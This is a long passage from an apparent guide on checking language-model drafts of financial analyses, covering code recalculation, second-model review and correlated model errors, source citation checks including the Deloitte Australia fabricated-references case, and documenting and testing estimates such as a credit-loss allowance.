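Code gives the same answer every time, and another person can read it and run it again. Rajpurohit and colleagues gave language models up to 100 financial calculations with all the inputs supplied. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 29% right. It got none of the growth rates or gross margins right, and it once reported a 9.44% fall as a 6.83% rise. A newer small model, Ministral 3 8B, got 72% right. OpenAI's GPT-5, which did only the first 50, got 49 right. Ordinary Python code supplied the correct answers, so its score of 100% was guaranteed.

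The results suggest that strong models rarely get simple arithmetic wrong when they have the right numbers. Even so, one error in 50 is too many for an analysis with several hundred figures, and doing the arithmetic with a program avoids such errors with almost no extra work.

In the system that Rajpurohit and colleagues built, code computes each result and stores it as a short, labeled note. The model writes a few sentences from the notes and cites the labels. A second piece of code rejects any text with a number that isn't in the notes or a label that doesn't exist. The model gets one more attempt, and if that fails too, the program fills in a fixed template. The FRC suggests a similar safeguard, a fixed rule that the figures in an output must be consistent with one another.

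Even when code does the arithmetic, a person or model still has to choose the inputs and the formula. *CIFQA* (2026) tested models on financial questions that require a lot of calculation. GPT-5.3 got 55% wrong, Gemini 3 got 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16%. The paper's own system does the calculations in code, and its error rate ranged from 4% to 31%, depending on which language model did the rest of the work. The choice of model would matter much less if arithmetic were the only problem.

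Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in 95 annual reports from Chinese liquor companies. They asked models for 14 financial indicators and compared step-by-step reasoning with a method in which the model picks out the inputs and writes a program to calculate the result. For indicators that combine the income statement and the balance sheet, such as days sales outstanding, the program method raised GPT-oss-120B's accuracy from 42.1% to 59.8%. About 40% of the answers were still wrong, even though a computer did the arithmetic. Some of the errors may come from converting the reports from scanned pages. A finance team can avoid much of this problem by linking each formula to named ledger accounts, so that the model doesn't have to select the inputs.

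If the code that produces the figures also checks them, the check will repeat any mistake in the code. A second person should therefore recalculate the most important figures using a separate method, at least when the code is new or someone has changed it.

### Using a second model as a checker

COSO's list of ways to control AI systems includes multi-model validation, in which a company compares outputs across independent models. The FRC also suggests having one model review another's work, or having several attempt the same task before a person or another model chooses the best answer. It argues that models differ in their abilities and biases, so one may detect what another missed. It adds that even the same model can usefully review its own text if its instructions for the review set different priorities from its instructions for the writing.

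A second model can also catch problems that a formula can't, such as a sentence about falling margins beside a table of rising ones, or a large charge that the draft never mentions. But this only helps if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and several studies have found that models often make the same mistakes.

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. It compared models in pairs and measured how often, when both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

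Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. A finance team would naturally choose two of the best models available, and those are more likely to share errors. Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

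The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two strangers would also agree on more than a third of their errors. The questions also came from general exams, not financial statements. On everyday calculation problems, Herambourg and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.65 between the failures of five leading models, although the models often failed in different ways.

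Later tests confirm that models share errors, but how much depends on the task and the pair of models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only 0.07.

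The average error correlation across all six leading models was 0.44. If every pair of *k* models has error correlation ρ, the models are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones, so six models at 0.44 are equivalent to fewer than two. A vote among many models can also be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

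*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is closer to the review of a draft. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and then plant 150 errors in them. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed the pieces in 900 sessions. One review by Claude in a new conversation plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

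The second company's model clearly helped, but both models missed the other 65 errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 96 together. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one review by each model.

Song also found that asking Claude for a second review in the same conversation gave significantly worse results than starting a new one. Fewer than three in ten of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real faults, so someone would have to check them all. Song used an automatic program to match findings with errors and couldn't verify the records of some of Claude's sessions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

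A second model's developer is a poor guide to whether the model will help. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to its hypothesis, a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the first model. Replacing the first model's verdict with the second's helped most, by 10 points, when their errors were least alike, and by only 3 points when their errors were most alike. This pattern is weak because it comes from just six combinations, but a company can easily test its own pair of models by giving both past drafts with known errors and counting the errors both miss.

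Code is better than a second language model for checking figures because it doesn't share a model's tendency to produce plausible but incorrect numbers. COSO's definition of multi-model validation also covers comparison with "deterministic benchmark algorithms", so a company that recalculates in code is following that recommendation. A second model is more useful for reviewing the text, and its approval shouldn't replace recalculating any figure.

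### Correct arithmetic on a wrong input

The draft's growth rate of 8.4% is calculated correctly ($240.0m / $221.5m − 1), but the $221.5m it uses for last year's revenue doesn't match the trial balances. A reviewer who repeats the calculation with the draft's own inputs will get the same answer and approve it. Taking last year's revenue from the locked data gives 9.1%.

When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, it gave revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6%. Every number matched a result the code had calculated, and the automatic check passed the answer at the first attempt. But the figures came from a sample file for another chipmaker, AMD. The answer also left out margins, an omission that a check of the numbers could not detect.

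They then measured the effect on 60 questions about company filings. In each source passage, they replaced the correct figure with one that was 18% or 27% too high or too low, and Mistral-7B answered from the altered passage. Checking the answers against the altered passages caught 35% of the errors, while checking them against the originals caught 77%. The 77% is an upper limit because the researchers knew which passage held the correct figure, which a company has to find out for itself. Asking the model five times didn't help, because its answers agreed with one another about as often as before, but none of the majority answers was right.

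Errors labelled as calculation errors can come from a wrong input. In the competition that Beskorovainyi entered, the two winning systems made 12 and 13 such errors. At least 11 and 12 of these, respectively, were on questions where the only calculation was to reverse a number's sign. The systems had mostly picked the wrong number or the wrong rule.

Locked data can be wrong too, and a recalculation can't detect a freight bill that a clerk posted to the wrong account. It also doesn't show why a figure changed, so it can't verify the draft's claim about freight costs.

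## Checking every statement against its source

A reviewer has to open the record behind each statement to find out where a wrong number came from, or whether the draft gives the right cause for a change. COSO advises companies to treat a language model's output as claims that need validation, because the output can be wrong even when it is worded confidently.

### Preparing the sources before drafting

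Before the model writes anything, a program divides every source document into passages and gives each a fixed identifier. In a contract or memo, a passage is usually a paragraph with its heading. In a trial balance, it is one account on one date. For example, "TB-2026-09-30-v2/5100" could stand for the materials account in the second version of the September trial balance. The identifier includes the version so that a citation still leads to the text the model used after someone replaces the document.

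Cited passages should be short enough to check and long enough to make sense. A citation to a 60-page loan agreement makes the reviewer search for the relevant clause, while a citation to a single sentence may leave out an exception in the next one. A cited table row should include its column headings and units.

The FRC describes this method in an example about board minutes. A program splits the minutes into segments with stable identifiers. Under its instructions, the model may include only points that come from the minutes and must cite the segment for each one. The FRC expects the citation requirement to reduce invented content and make the result easier for reviewers to check.

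Source identifiers don't help if the text they point to is garbled. In one of COSO's teaching cases, a legal team's tool found termination clauses accurately in clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes, so the team began sending doubtful scans to a person. A finance team can find such problems early by comparing a few extracted passages from each document type with the originals.

Each statement needs its own citation, even when several share a sentence. The draft's four sentences contain eight statements. The second sentence gives the size of the fall in gross margin, the new margin and the cause. A single citation to the trial balances would support both figures but make the cause look supported too. For a calculated figure, the citation should list the inputs and the formula.

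The model also needs the option to write "no source found". If it must always cite something, it may attach a passage that only sounds right. A program can reject identifiers that don't exist, but checking whether a real passage supports the statement is harder to automate.

### Ranking the sources

Company records often disagree, so the team should decide in advance which ones take priority. A workable order for the manufacturer is:

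1. the ledger and signed contracts
2. reports filed with the SEC
3. internal memos, emails and presentations
4. outside commentary, such as news articles and analysts' notes

The ledger and contracts record the transactions and terms themselves. Filed reports summarise the ledger, but officers have certified them. A memo records what one person understood when they wrote it, and outside commentators mostly work from figures the company has already published. An earnings release ranks between filed reports and memos because the company stands behind it, but it often comes out before the 10-Q and carries no officers' certifications.

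The ranking shows which source to cite, but a high-ranking source can still be wrong. If the ledger and last year's 10-Q give different revenue for the same quarter, the reviewer needs to find out why before using either. An accountant may have posted a late entry or moved an item between accounts.

The best source also depends on the statement. The ledger shows how much less a customer bought, but an email from that customer is better evidence of why. Auditing standards generally treat evidence from independent outsiders as more reliable than evidence from inside the company. This applies to outsiders with direct knowledge, such as a bank confirming a loan balance, but a journalist writing about the company rarely has such knowledge.

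### Four questions for each citation

A program can check that a cited document exists if it has an identifier. A person should open any other source, such as a news article or an accounting standard, to confirm that it exists.

**Is it the current version?** In another of COSO's examples, outdated payment terms from a customer contract distorted a model's forecast of a company's cash. The company then required its forecasting models to take payment terms from a checked collection of current contracts. The team needs a list of which documents replaced which, because a document's date doesn't show whether its terms are current. A contract from 2023 may still apply in full or may have changed last month.

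The reviewer reads the cited passage and the text around it, then checks that the statement gives the same amount, unit, period and degree of certainty. A passage about expected savings doesn't support a statement about savings already made.

Checking whether another record contradicts a statement usually takes longest, because the reviewer has to look beyond the cited passage. A practical way to do this is to search the higher-ranked sources for the same item and period.

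The draft's revenue growth shows why all four questions are necessary. The model took last year's revenue of $221.5m from the earnings release for the third quarter of 2025. The company later corrected the figure to $220.0m in its 10-Q. The release exists and contains $221.5m, so a reviewer who only opened the citation and looked for the number would approve it. A reviewer who also asked whether the figure was current, or looked for a contradiction, would find the 10-Q. Using $220.0m gives 9.1% growth, which matches the recalculation.

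After finding a wrong input, the reviewer should look for other figures that depend on it. With the wrong revenue figure of $221.5m, last year's gross margin would have been 36.4%, and the fall to 35.0% would have been 1.4 percentage points. The draft gives the fall as 1.0 percentage points, so the model apparently used the right revenue for the margin and the wrong one for growth. The team should mark the earnings release as superseded, or next year's draft may repeat the error.

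### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review whether the IT system behind automated penalties for jobseekers on welfare followed policy and business rules. The resulting report, which was not a financial one, was 237 pages long and cost A$440,000, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

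The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the references in Deloitte's report before publication. On 1 July 2025, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers, according to the department's *Documents Released Under FOI* (freedom of information). The report also cited a book that didn't exist, but that reference had no link, so a check for broken links couldn't find it.

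Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the problem after publication. He noticed the title of a book supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and it seemed to be outside her field. He then found up to 20 errors. Paoli (2025), writing in Fortune, also reports references to non-existent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

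A journalist's query to the department described errors in how the report cited the court case. The report attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that had no such paragraphs, and it misspelled the judge's name. In three places, it gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

Deloitte replied to the first questions on 22 August that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and didn't affect the substance. Its proposed corrections included changing six footnotes, which had cited the invented book at six different page ranges, to cite the same chapter of a real book without page numbers. One chapter seems unlikely to have been the basis for all six statements. Rudge raised a similar concern about the revised report, according to the Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. Several real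 references had replaced single invented ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

In the same query, the journalist disputed Deloitte's use of a real article, which the report had cited under the wrong title. The journalist wrote that Deloitte used it to justify a modular computer system, even though the article argued against excessively restrictive welfare conditions. Deloitte called the claim of a conflict misguided, because it thought a modular system would make it easier to treat people individually. A reviewer can check in minutes whether an article exists, but may need an expert to judge whether it supports a recommendation.

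A second release, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, contains the department's letter of 8 September. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that it had not been told about these uses and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. CFO Dive later reported that Deloitte had paid.

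The department published a corrected version on 3 October. Eleven days later, Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter, and its Australian chief executive admitted there that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed. Its page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), lists another set of corrections on 3 February 2026.

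Similar problems emerged in 2026 in a second Deloitte report, on a proposed merger of universities in Western Australia. It contained invented references and wrong totals, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises a Guardian article. One scenario gave the total of A$514m and A$145m in costs as A$399m instead of A$659m. The state suspended Deloitte from most government contracts for three months and sought the return of its A$166,000 fee, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

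### How often citations are right

The Australian department checked the first report's references one by one, which gives a rough error rate for a real document. The reviewer marked about a third of the roughly 140 entries in the main report's table "Review required". For about 20 entries, the reviewer couldn't find the cited work or concluded that it didn't exist. Most of the other marked entries had smaller faults, such as a wrong year, a misspelled name or an outdated version.

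These figures don't measure how often a model's citations are wrong, because people also worked on the references and nobody recorded who wrote which. The reviewer's notes mostly cover titles, dates, authors and links, so a reference marked "Accurate" could still fail to support the sentence it was attached to.

The department's check wasn't fully consistent either. The report cited an ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017, although it was number 2. The reviewer flagged the mistake in three footnotes but marked the same reference "Accurate" in two others. A finance team can avoid this by checking each source's title, date and version once, in a shared list, and then checking separately whether the source supports each statement that cites it.

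The case for citation rules in finance is mostly practical reasoning. The FRC gives no figures for how much such rules reduce invented content. COSO suggests tracking the share of outputs with complete citations and the share of summaries that need correction, but reports no results for these measures. A high share of statements with citations would be weak evidence of accuracy. In the test by Rajpurohit and colleagues, every number in the answer about NVIDIA matched a cited calculation, but the figures were AMD's.

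A company can estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of citations from past drafts and having someone answer the four questions for each. The sample needs to be fairly large. If 3 of 60 citations fail, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. If none of the 60 fail, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. The team should count invented records, old versions and unsupported statements separately because each has a different remedy.

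### Testing a causal explanation

The draft attributes the lower gross margin to freight. Suppose it cites a memo in which the logistics manager reports higher freight bills. The memo is real, current and correct, since freight rose by $0.8m. But it doesn't mention the margin, so it supports only the statement that freight costs rose.

The reviewer should first test whether the proposed cause is large enough to explain the change. Gross margin is 100% minus the sum of each direct cost's share of revenue, so a cost can lower the margin only if its share rises.

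| Cost | Third quarter 2025 | Share of revenue | Third quarter 2026 | Share of revenue | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | $88.0m | 40.0% | $98.4m | 41.0% | +1.0 point |
| Freight | $8.8m | 4.0% | $9.6m | 4.0% | None |
| Other | $44.0m | 20.0% | $48.0m | 20.0% | None |
| Cost of sales | $140.8m | 64.0% | $156.0m | 65.0% | +1.0 point |

Only materials took a larger share of revenue, so they account for the whole fall. At last year's share, they would have cost $96.0m, which is $2.4m less.

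The table doesn't show why materials took a larger share of revenue. Suppliers may have raised their prices, the factory may have wasted more, or customers may have bought more of the products that need the most material. The manufacturer may also have cut its own prices, or a clerk may have posted another cost to the materials account.

The reviewer can test each explanation by checking what else it implies. If lower selling prices were the only cause, every cost would take a larger share of revenue, with freight rising to 4.1% and other costs to 20.5%. Neither share changed, so a price cut is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If suppliers' prices were the only cause, they would have risen by about 2.5%, because $96.0m plus 2.5% is $98.4m. The purchasing department can compare that increase with its invoices. More waste would mean more material used per finished product. If customers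 switching products were the only cause, the margin on each product could be the same as last year.

The reviewer should then ask the manager responsible for materials what happened and request a document that supports the answer. The question should be open, because the manager could easily agree with the draft's explanation if shown it. If several causes contributed, the reviewer should put an amount on each and check that the amounts add up to the $2.4m.

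Until the team has a source that explains the higher material costs, the draft should state only what the table shows: "Gross margin fell by 1.0 percentage point to 35.0%, because materials rose from 40.0% to 41.0% of revenue."

### Finding what the draft left out

Checking a draft's citations won't reveal a lawsuit that the draft omits. To find omissions, someone has to read the sources and compare the draft against them. In the FRC's example, the auditor must read the board minutes as well as the model's summary.

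The practical way to check a quarterly analysis for omissions is to list the items it should mention. Someone who knows the business should write this list without using the model and before reading the draft, because fluent text can make it harder to think of what is missing.

| Expected item | Where to look |
|---|---|
| One-off charges | Large ledger entries, and entries in rarely used accounts |
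| New debt | Loan agreements, bank statements and board minutes |
| Disputes | The legal department's list of claims, and bills from outside lawyers |
| Events after the quarter's end | Board minutes, bank receipts and notices of customer insolvency from October onwards |

The team needs a minimum amount for ledger entries, or the list will be too long to use. For the manufacturer, $1.1m would be a reasonable starting point, since it is 5% of the quarter's pre-tax income. That would catch a $2.0m legal settlement. Disputes and new loan terms should go on the list whatever the amount, because their eventual cost may be much larger than anything in the ledger so far.

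The search for later events has to continue until the company files its 10-Q, which for the manufacturer could be as late as 9 November. Some events, such as the bankruptcy of a customer who was already in trouble, provide new evidence about conditions that existed on 30 September and may change the quarter's figures. Others, such as a factory fire in October, don't change the figures but may need a mention.

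The reviewer then compares the list with the draft and marks each item as covered, missing or deliberately left out. A deliberate omission needs a short reason, so that the CFO can disagree with it.

A reviewer can look for missing entries by checking that each regular entry from the previous quarter appears again or has a reason to be absent. Searching the ledger for large entries can't reveal these gaps. In one of COSO's cases, an AI system recorded expected expenses based on past invoices, but it failed to record a monthly expense after the supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills. The company noticed only when it compared the month's results with what it expected.

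Whole documents can be missing too. COSO describes a marketing team whose model kept producing summaries after one of its data sources had stopped updating, and the summaries left out a major competitor's new product. Before drafting begins, the finance team should check that it has every expected document, including the minutes of each board meeting and the latest list of legal claims, and that the documents cover the full quarter.

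## Marking estimates and recording assumptions

The draft's last sentence reads, "The allowance for credit losses is adequate at $3.2m." Recalculation confirmed only that the amount matches the ledger. The accounting department estimated that amount by choosing a loss rate, and the language model added the word "adequate" although nobody in the company had reached that conclusion. A reader can't tell that the amount is an estimate or that nobody had judged it adequate, because the sentence looks just like the one about revenue.

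### Four kinds of amount

An amount in the draft can be recorded, calculated from recorded amounts, estimated by management, or supplied by the model because the records had no figure. Each type needs its own mark because the reviewer has to check it differently.

| Kind of amount | Example | Mark in the text | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded amount | Revenue of $240.0m | The ledger account and the version of the trial balance | Compares it with the ledger |
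| Calculation | Gross margin of 35.0% | "Calculated", with the inputs and formula | Repeats the calculation |
| Management's estimate | Allowance of $3.2m | The word "estimate" in the sentence, and a reference to the assumption register | Examines the method, data and assumptions |
| Gap the model filled | Materials cost of one product line, when the ledger has only the total | "No figure in the records", and no amount | Looks for a record or asks a manager for an estimate |

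The marks for recorded amounts and calculations can go in a note or a link. The word "estimate" should be in the sentence itself, because people copy sentences into slides and emails without the notes.

The allowance is in the ledger, but it is an estimate, so it needs the estimate mark, and so does any calculation that uses it. For example, gross receivables of $128.0m minus the allowance come to $124.8m, which looks exact but depends on the loss rate. Applied strictly, this rule would require marking every profit figure, since profit always contains estimates. A practical compromise is to mark the figures that use an estimate directly and to name the largest estimates once, next to operating income.

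Gaps are the most dangerous of the four. Suppose the ledger records only a total of $98.4m for materials, but the draft splits it between two product lines. The model found in an old presentation that one line used 42% of materials, so it wrote $41.3m for that line and $57.1m for the other. The two amounts add up to the ledger total, so checking the total reveals no error. If the draft presents $41.3m as a recorded amount, the reviewer has no reason to ask about the 42%. Labelling it a calculation would be just as misleading, because anyone who multiplies $98.4m by 42% will get $41.3m and approve it.

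A program can catch many of these gaps by checking that every recorded amount matches a ledger account and that every calculation uses only recorded amounts. The 42% matches no account, so the program would reject both product-line figures.

The guess may still be sensible, and a manager who has looked into it can adopt it as an estimate. Until then, it should stay out of the text. The marks only show where an amount comes from, so a separate label is needed to show how likely it is to be right.

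### How auditors examine an estimate

The US standard for auditing estimates is the PCAOB's *AS 2501*. Auditors following it can test how the company made the estimate, develop their own figure for comparison, look at what happened after the balance sheet date, or combine these approaches. The international standard, ISA 540 (Revised), offers the same options. The Philippines adopted its full text as the AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*.

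When auditors test how the company made an estimate, they examine the method, data and assumptions. For the manufacturer's allowance, the method could be a single loss rate for all receivables or a separate rate for each age group. Auditors evaluate whether the accounting rules permit the method and whether it suits the company. If the company has found that two methods give significantly different amounts, the PCAOB requires auditors to understand why the company chose the one it used.

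The data are the receivables and their due dates, which must be accurate, complete and detailed enough for the estimate. Errors in them can be hard to see. If staff extend an invoice's due date whenever a customer asks for more time, the customer never appears overdue and the allowance is too low.

The loss rate is an assumption. Under ISA 540, information is data if someone can observe it directly or get it from an outside party, or if it comes from analysing data with a technique that has a well-established theoretical basis. Anything else is an assumption. The manufacturer's losses last year are data, but using them to set this year's loss rate assumes that customers will default at the same rate.

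An assumption needs a reasonable basis and must fit economic conditions, the company's recent experience and the assumptions in the company's other estimates. If the manufacturer's cash forecast has customers paying later than last year, an allowance based on no change in their ability to pay needs an explanation. Assumptions carried over from earlier periods need checking too. Under ISA 540, auditors should consider whether a method, assumption or data source that management has not changed still suits current circumstances.

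The accounting rules also don't allow the manufacturer to rely on last year's loss rate alone, with or without a new option that simplifies the estimate. The rules require a forecast for credit losses, which was the hardest part for smaller companies, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The new option lets companies skip the forecast and assume that current conditions will continue. Deloitte's *FASB Amends Guidance on the Measurement of Credit Losses for Accounts Receivable* (2025) explains that the option is open to all companies for financial years beginning after 15 December 2025, so the manufacturer could use it. It would still have to adjust past loss rates for current conditions. For example, it would have to consider a customer's financial distress even if that customer has paid on time so far (EY, 2025).

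Both auditing standards apply to auditors, not companies. Auditors will test significant estimates in the annual audit, though not in the quarterly review, and someone will then have to explain the loss rate. An accountant who tries in February to remember the reason for a September rate may well come up with one that fits the result. The preparer should therefore write down the reason when choosing the rate, and note whether a person or the model proposed it.

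The standards leave much of this to judgement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, is consulting on how ISA 540 works in practice through a survey, *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026). The FRC reported in its July 2026 comments, available from the IAASB (2026), that some audit firms want more guidance on complex estimates such as modelled credit losses.

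### Assumptions that go out of date

Two of COSO's examples involve an assumption that was once correct. They are teaching examples with no amounts, so they show how such errors arise but not how often.

In one case, an AI system missed a monthly expense after the supplier switched to quarterly bills. The missing entry was an accrual, a cost the company records before the bill arrives. Suppose one of the manufacturer's suppliers charges $0.3m a month and, from July, sends a single bill in October. If the system records nothing until then, third-quarter costs are $0.9m too low. The preparer should treat such a missing amount as an estimate too, because the PCAOB's definition of an estimate includes a decision not to record something.

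In COSO's case, the omission lengthened the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added an alert for changes in billing patterns, a review of the accrual rules at every close, and limits above which someone must investigate a variance immediately. The alert is probably the most useful, because it can reveal a change before the accounts are wrong, while a variance limit catches only errors that exceed it.

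The other example is the cash forecast with outdated payment terms. Suppose a customer buys $5.0m of goods a month and its terms change from 30 to 60 days. A forecast that uses the old terms shows $5.0m arriving a month too early. The total is right, but the company might plan to repay a loan with money it doesn't have yet. Using current contracts, as in COSO's example, corrects the terms. But customers don't always pay on time, so the team should also compare the forecast with actual payment dates.

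### The assumption register

An assumption register gives each assumption an owner and a date, so that someone notices when it no longer holds. Neither auditing standard prescribes one. Its fields cover matters that ISA 540 suggests auditors consider, such as the basis for an assumption, the alternatives and the approval. The manufacturer's entry for the loss rate could look like this:

| Field | What to record | Entry for the allowance |
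|---|---|---|
| Assumption | What has to be true for the estimate to be right | Customers will fail to pay the same share of receivables as last year |
| Value | The figure and its unit | 2.5% of $128.0m, or $3.2m |
| Source | The record behind the value | Last year's loss rate |
| Date | The period the source covers | 2025 |
| Owner | The person who can explain and change the value | Credit manager |
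| Alternatives considered | Other defensible values, including any that contradict the chosen one | 3.4%, from the schedule of overdue accounts at 30 September 2026, or $4.35m |
| Effect of a reasonable change | The change in the estimate and in profit | Half a percentage point changes the allowance and pre-tax income by $0.64m |
| Approval | Name and date, or "open" | Open, because the two rates give amounts $1.15m apart |

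The model can fill in some fields, but the owner has to confirm them, and someone else should approve the entry. Salespeople who earn commission shouldn't own the loss rate, since a low rate makes their customers look better. ISA 540 describes a similar separation at large financial institutions, where the people who check valuations may have pay that doesn't depend on the products they value.

People would soon stop reading a register with hundreds of entries. The PCAOB's list of assumptions that are ordinarily significant is a good guide to what to include. It covers assumptions where a small change has a large effect, those open to manipulation or bias, those that nobody can observe directly, and those that depend on the company carrying out a plan.

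The most important assumption may be one that nobody has stated, such as "this supplier bills monthly". Asking the model to list its assumptions is a useful start, but the list may omit assumptions like this. The reviewer can find them more reliably by looking for the record behind each input to an estimate, since any input without a record is an assumption. The reviewer should also ask what would have to change for the calculation to give a wrong answer.

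### Recalculating the allowance

A schedule of overdue accounts groups receivables by how late they are and applies a higher loss rate to older ones. These figures would produce the manufacturer's 3.4%:

| Age on 30 September | Receivables | Expected loss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | $100.0m | 1% | $1.00m |
| 1–30 days overdue | $16.0m | 5% | $0.80m |
| 31–90 days overdue | $7.0m | 15% | $1.05m |
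| More than 90 days overdue | $5.0m | 30% | $1.50m |
| Total | $128.0m | 3.4% | $4.35m |

Receivables more than 30 days late make up less than a tenth of the total but more than half of the expected loss. If customers start paying later, the schedule's loss estimate rises, but a fixed rate of 2.5% doesn't reflect the change. The recorded allowance of $3.2m is $1.15m below the schedule's result, so it is about a quarter too low if the schedule is right.

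The schedule's four loss rates are also assumptions, because someone chose them. Raising the rate for the oldest group from 30% to 40% would add $0.50m, and raising the rate for the next-oldest group from 15% to 20% would add $0.35m. Both increases could easily happen together in a recession, so the reviewer should test combinations as well as single changes.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a result changes when an assumption changes. The table below varies the assumption in steps of half a percentage point and also includes the schedule's 3.4%. It assumes that the company records the whole difference in the third quarter as an operating expense. Last year's operating income was $22.0m.

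| Loss rate | Allowance | Difference from recorded amount | Operating income | Growth from last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | $2.56m | –$0.64m | $24.64m | 12.0% |
| 2.5% (recorded) | $3.20m | None | $24.00m | 9.1% |
| 3.0% | $3.84m | +$0.64m | $23.36m | 6.2% |
| 3.4% (schedule) | $4.35m | +$1.15m | $22.85m | 3.9% |
| 3.5% | $4.48m | +$1.28m | $22.72m | 3.3% |
| 4.0% | $5.12m | +$1.92m | $22.08m | 0.4% |

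The choice of rate affects growth in operating income more than the size of the allowance suggests. At 3.4%, growth falls from 9.1% to 3.9%, and at about 4.1% it falls to zero. Whether a $1.15m difference is material, and who decides, are questions for escalation.

Auditors might count only part of the difference as an error. If evidence supports a range of reasonable estimates and the recorded amount is outside it, the misstatement under the PCAOB's rules is the gap between the recorded amount and the nearest end of the range. With a reasonable range of 3.0–4.0%, the misstatement would be $0.64m. A company shouldn't widen the range to make the error smaller, because every rate in it needs evidence.

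The reviewer should also compare the choices made in different estimates. ISA 540 treats it as a possible sign of bias when a company has a suitable range for several assumptions and each time picks the end that gives the most favourable result. Each choice may be defensible by itself, so the pattern is easier to see in a single register than in separate memos.

### Comparing past estimates with outcomes

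The best test of a loss rate is to compare the allowance with what customers later failed to pay. If the manufacturer had an allowance of $2.6m on 31 December 2025 and has since written off $3.1m of the receivables it held on that date, the allowance was $0.5m too low. The comparison should leave out losses on later sales and deduct from the write-offs anything the company later recovered. Customers take about 49 days to pay on average, so the company will know the outcome of most of a quarter's receivables within a few months, and the team can repeat the comparison every quarter.

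A shortfall doesn't prove that the December allowance was wrong, because a customer may have gone bankrupt in March for reasons nobody could have known in December. ISA 540 treats the shortfall as a possible misstatement if it comes from information that management had or should have had when it finalised the accounts.

COSO suggests measuring forecast accuracy by mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. For an allowance, the team should also record whether each estimate was too high or too low. A company whose allowance is always 10% too low has the same score as one whose allowance is 10% too high half the time and 10% too low the other half, but only the first regularly overstates its receivables. In another COSO example, a company retrains its forecasting model or returns to an earlier version if the error exceeds a set limit for two periods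 in a row. A similar rule could require the owner of a loss rate to justify it again.

### Evidence against the chosen rate

Auditors must consider evidence that contradicts an estimate as well as evidence that supports it, and ISA 540 forbids them to design tests that favour either. Preparers should do the same. A language model can probably write a convincing justification for 2.5% if asked, so it is better to ask it for every record that suggests a different rate. Someone other than the rate's owner should then read those records.

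For the manufacturer, the schedule of overdue accounts is the strongest evidence against 2.5%, because it is more recent and shows how late customers are in paying. The credit manager's notes could suggest that even 3.4% is too low. If a customer may never pay the $1.4m it owes, the reviewer should check which age group the debt is in. If the debt is less than 30 days overdue, the schedule allows for a loss of only $0.07m.

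If several customers in the oldest group paid in October, their payments may support a lower rate, because the schedule may overstate the losses. Later payments are weaker evidence because other things are more likely to have changed since 30 September.

### The rewritten sentence

Until someone with the authority to do so has chosen a rate, the draft should give both amounts and leave out "adequate":

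"The recorded allowance for credit losses is $3.2m, an estimate based on last year's loss rate of 2.5%. The estimated rate based on the schedule of overdue accounts at 30 September is 3.4%, which would increase the allowance by $1.15m to $4.35m. Management has not yet decided which rate to use."

If management chooses 3.4%, the accountants record another $1.15m of expense, and the reviewer repeats the recalculation as after any late entry.

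## Labelling how certain each statement is

The rewritten sentence shows the CFO that the allowance is an estimate, but not how likely any statement in the draft is to be right. A confidence label shows the reviewer how certain a statement is and on what grounds. A reviewer can check all eight statements in the manufacturer's draft, but a full analysis may have several hundred, and the reviewer may then rely on labels to decide what to check first.

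### Four ways to produce a label

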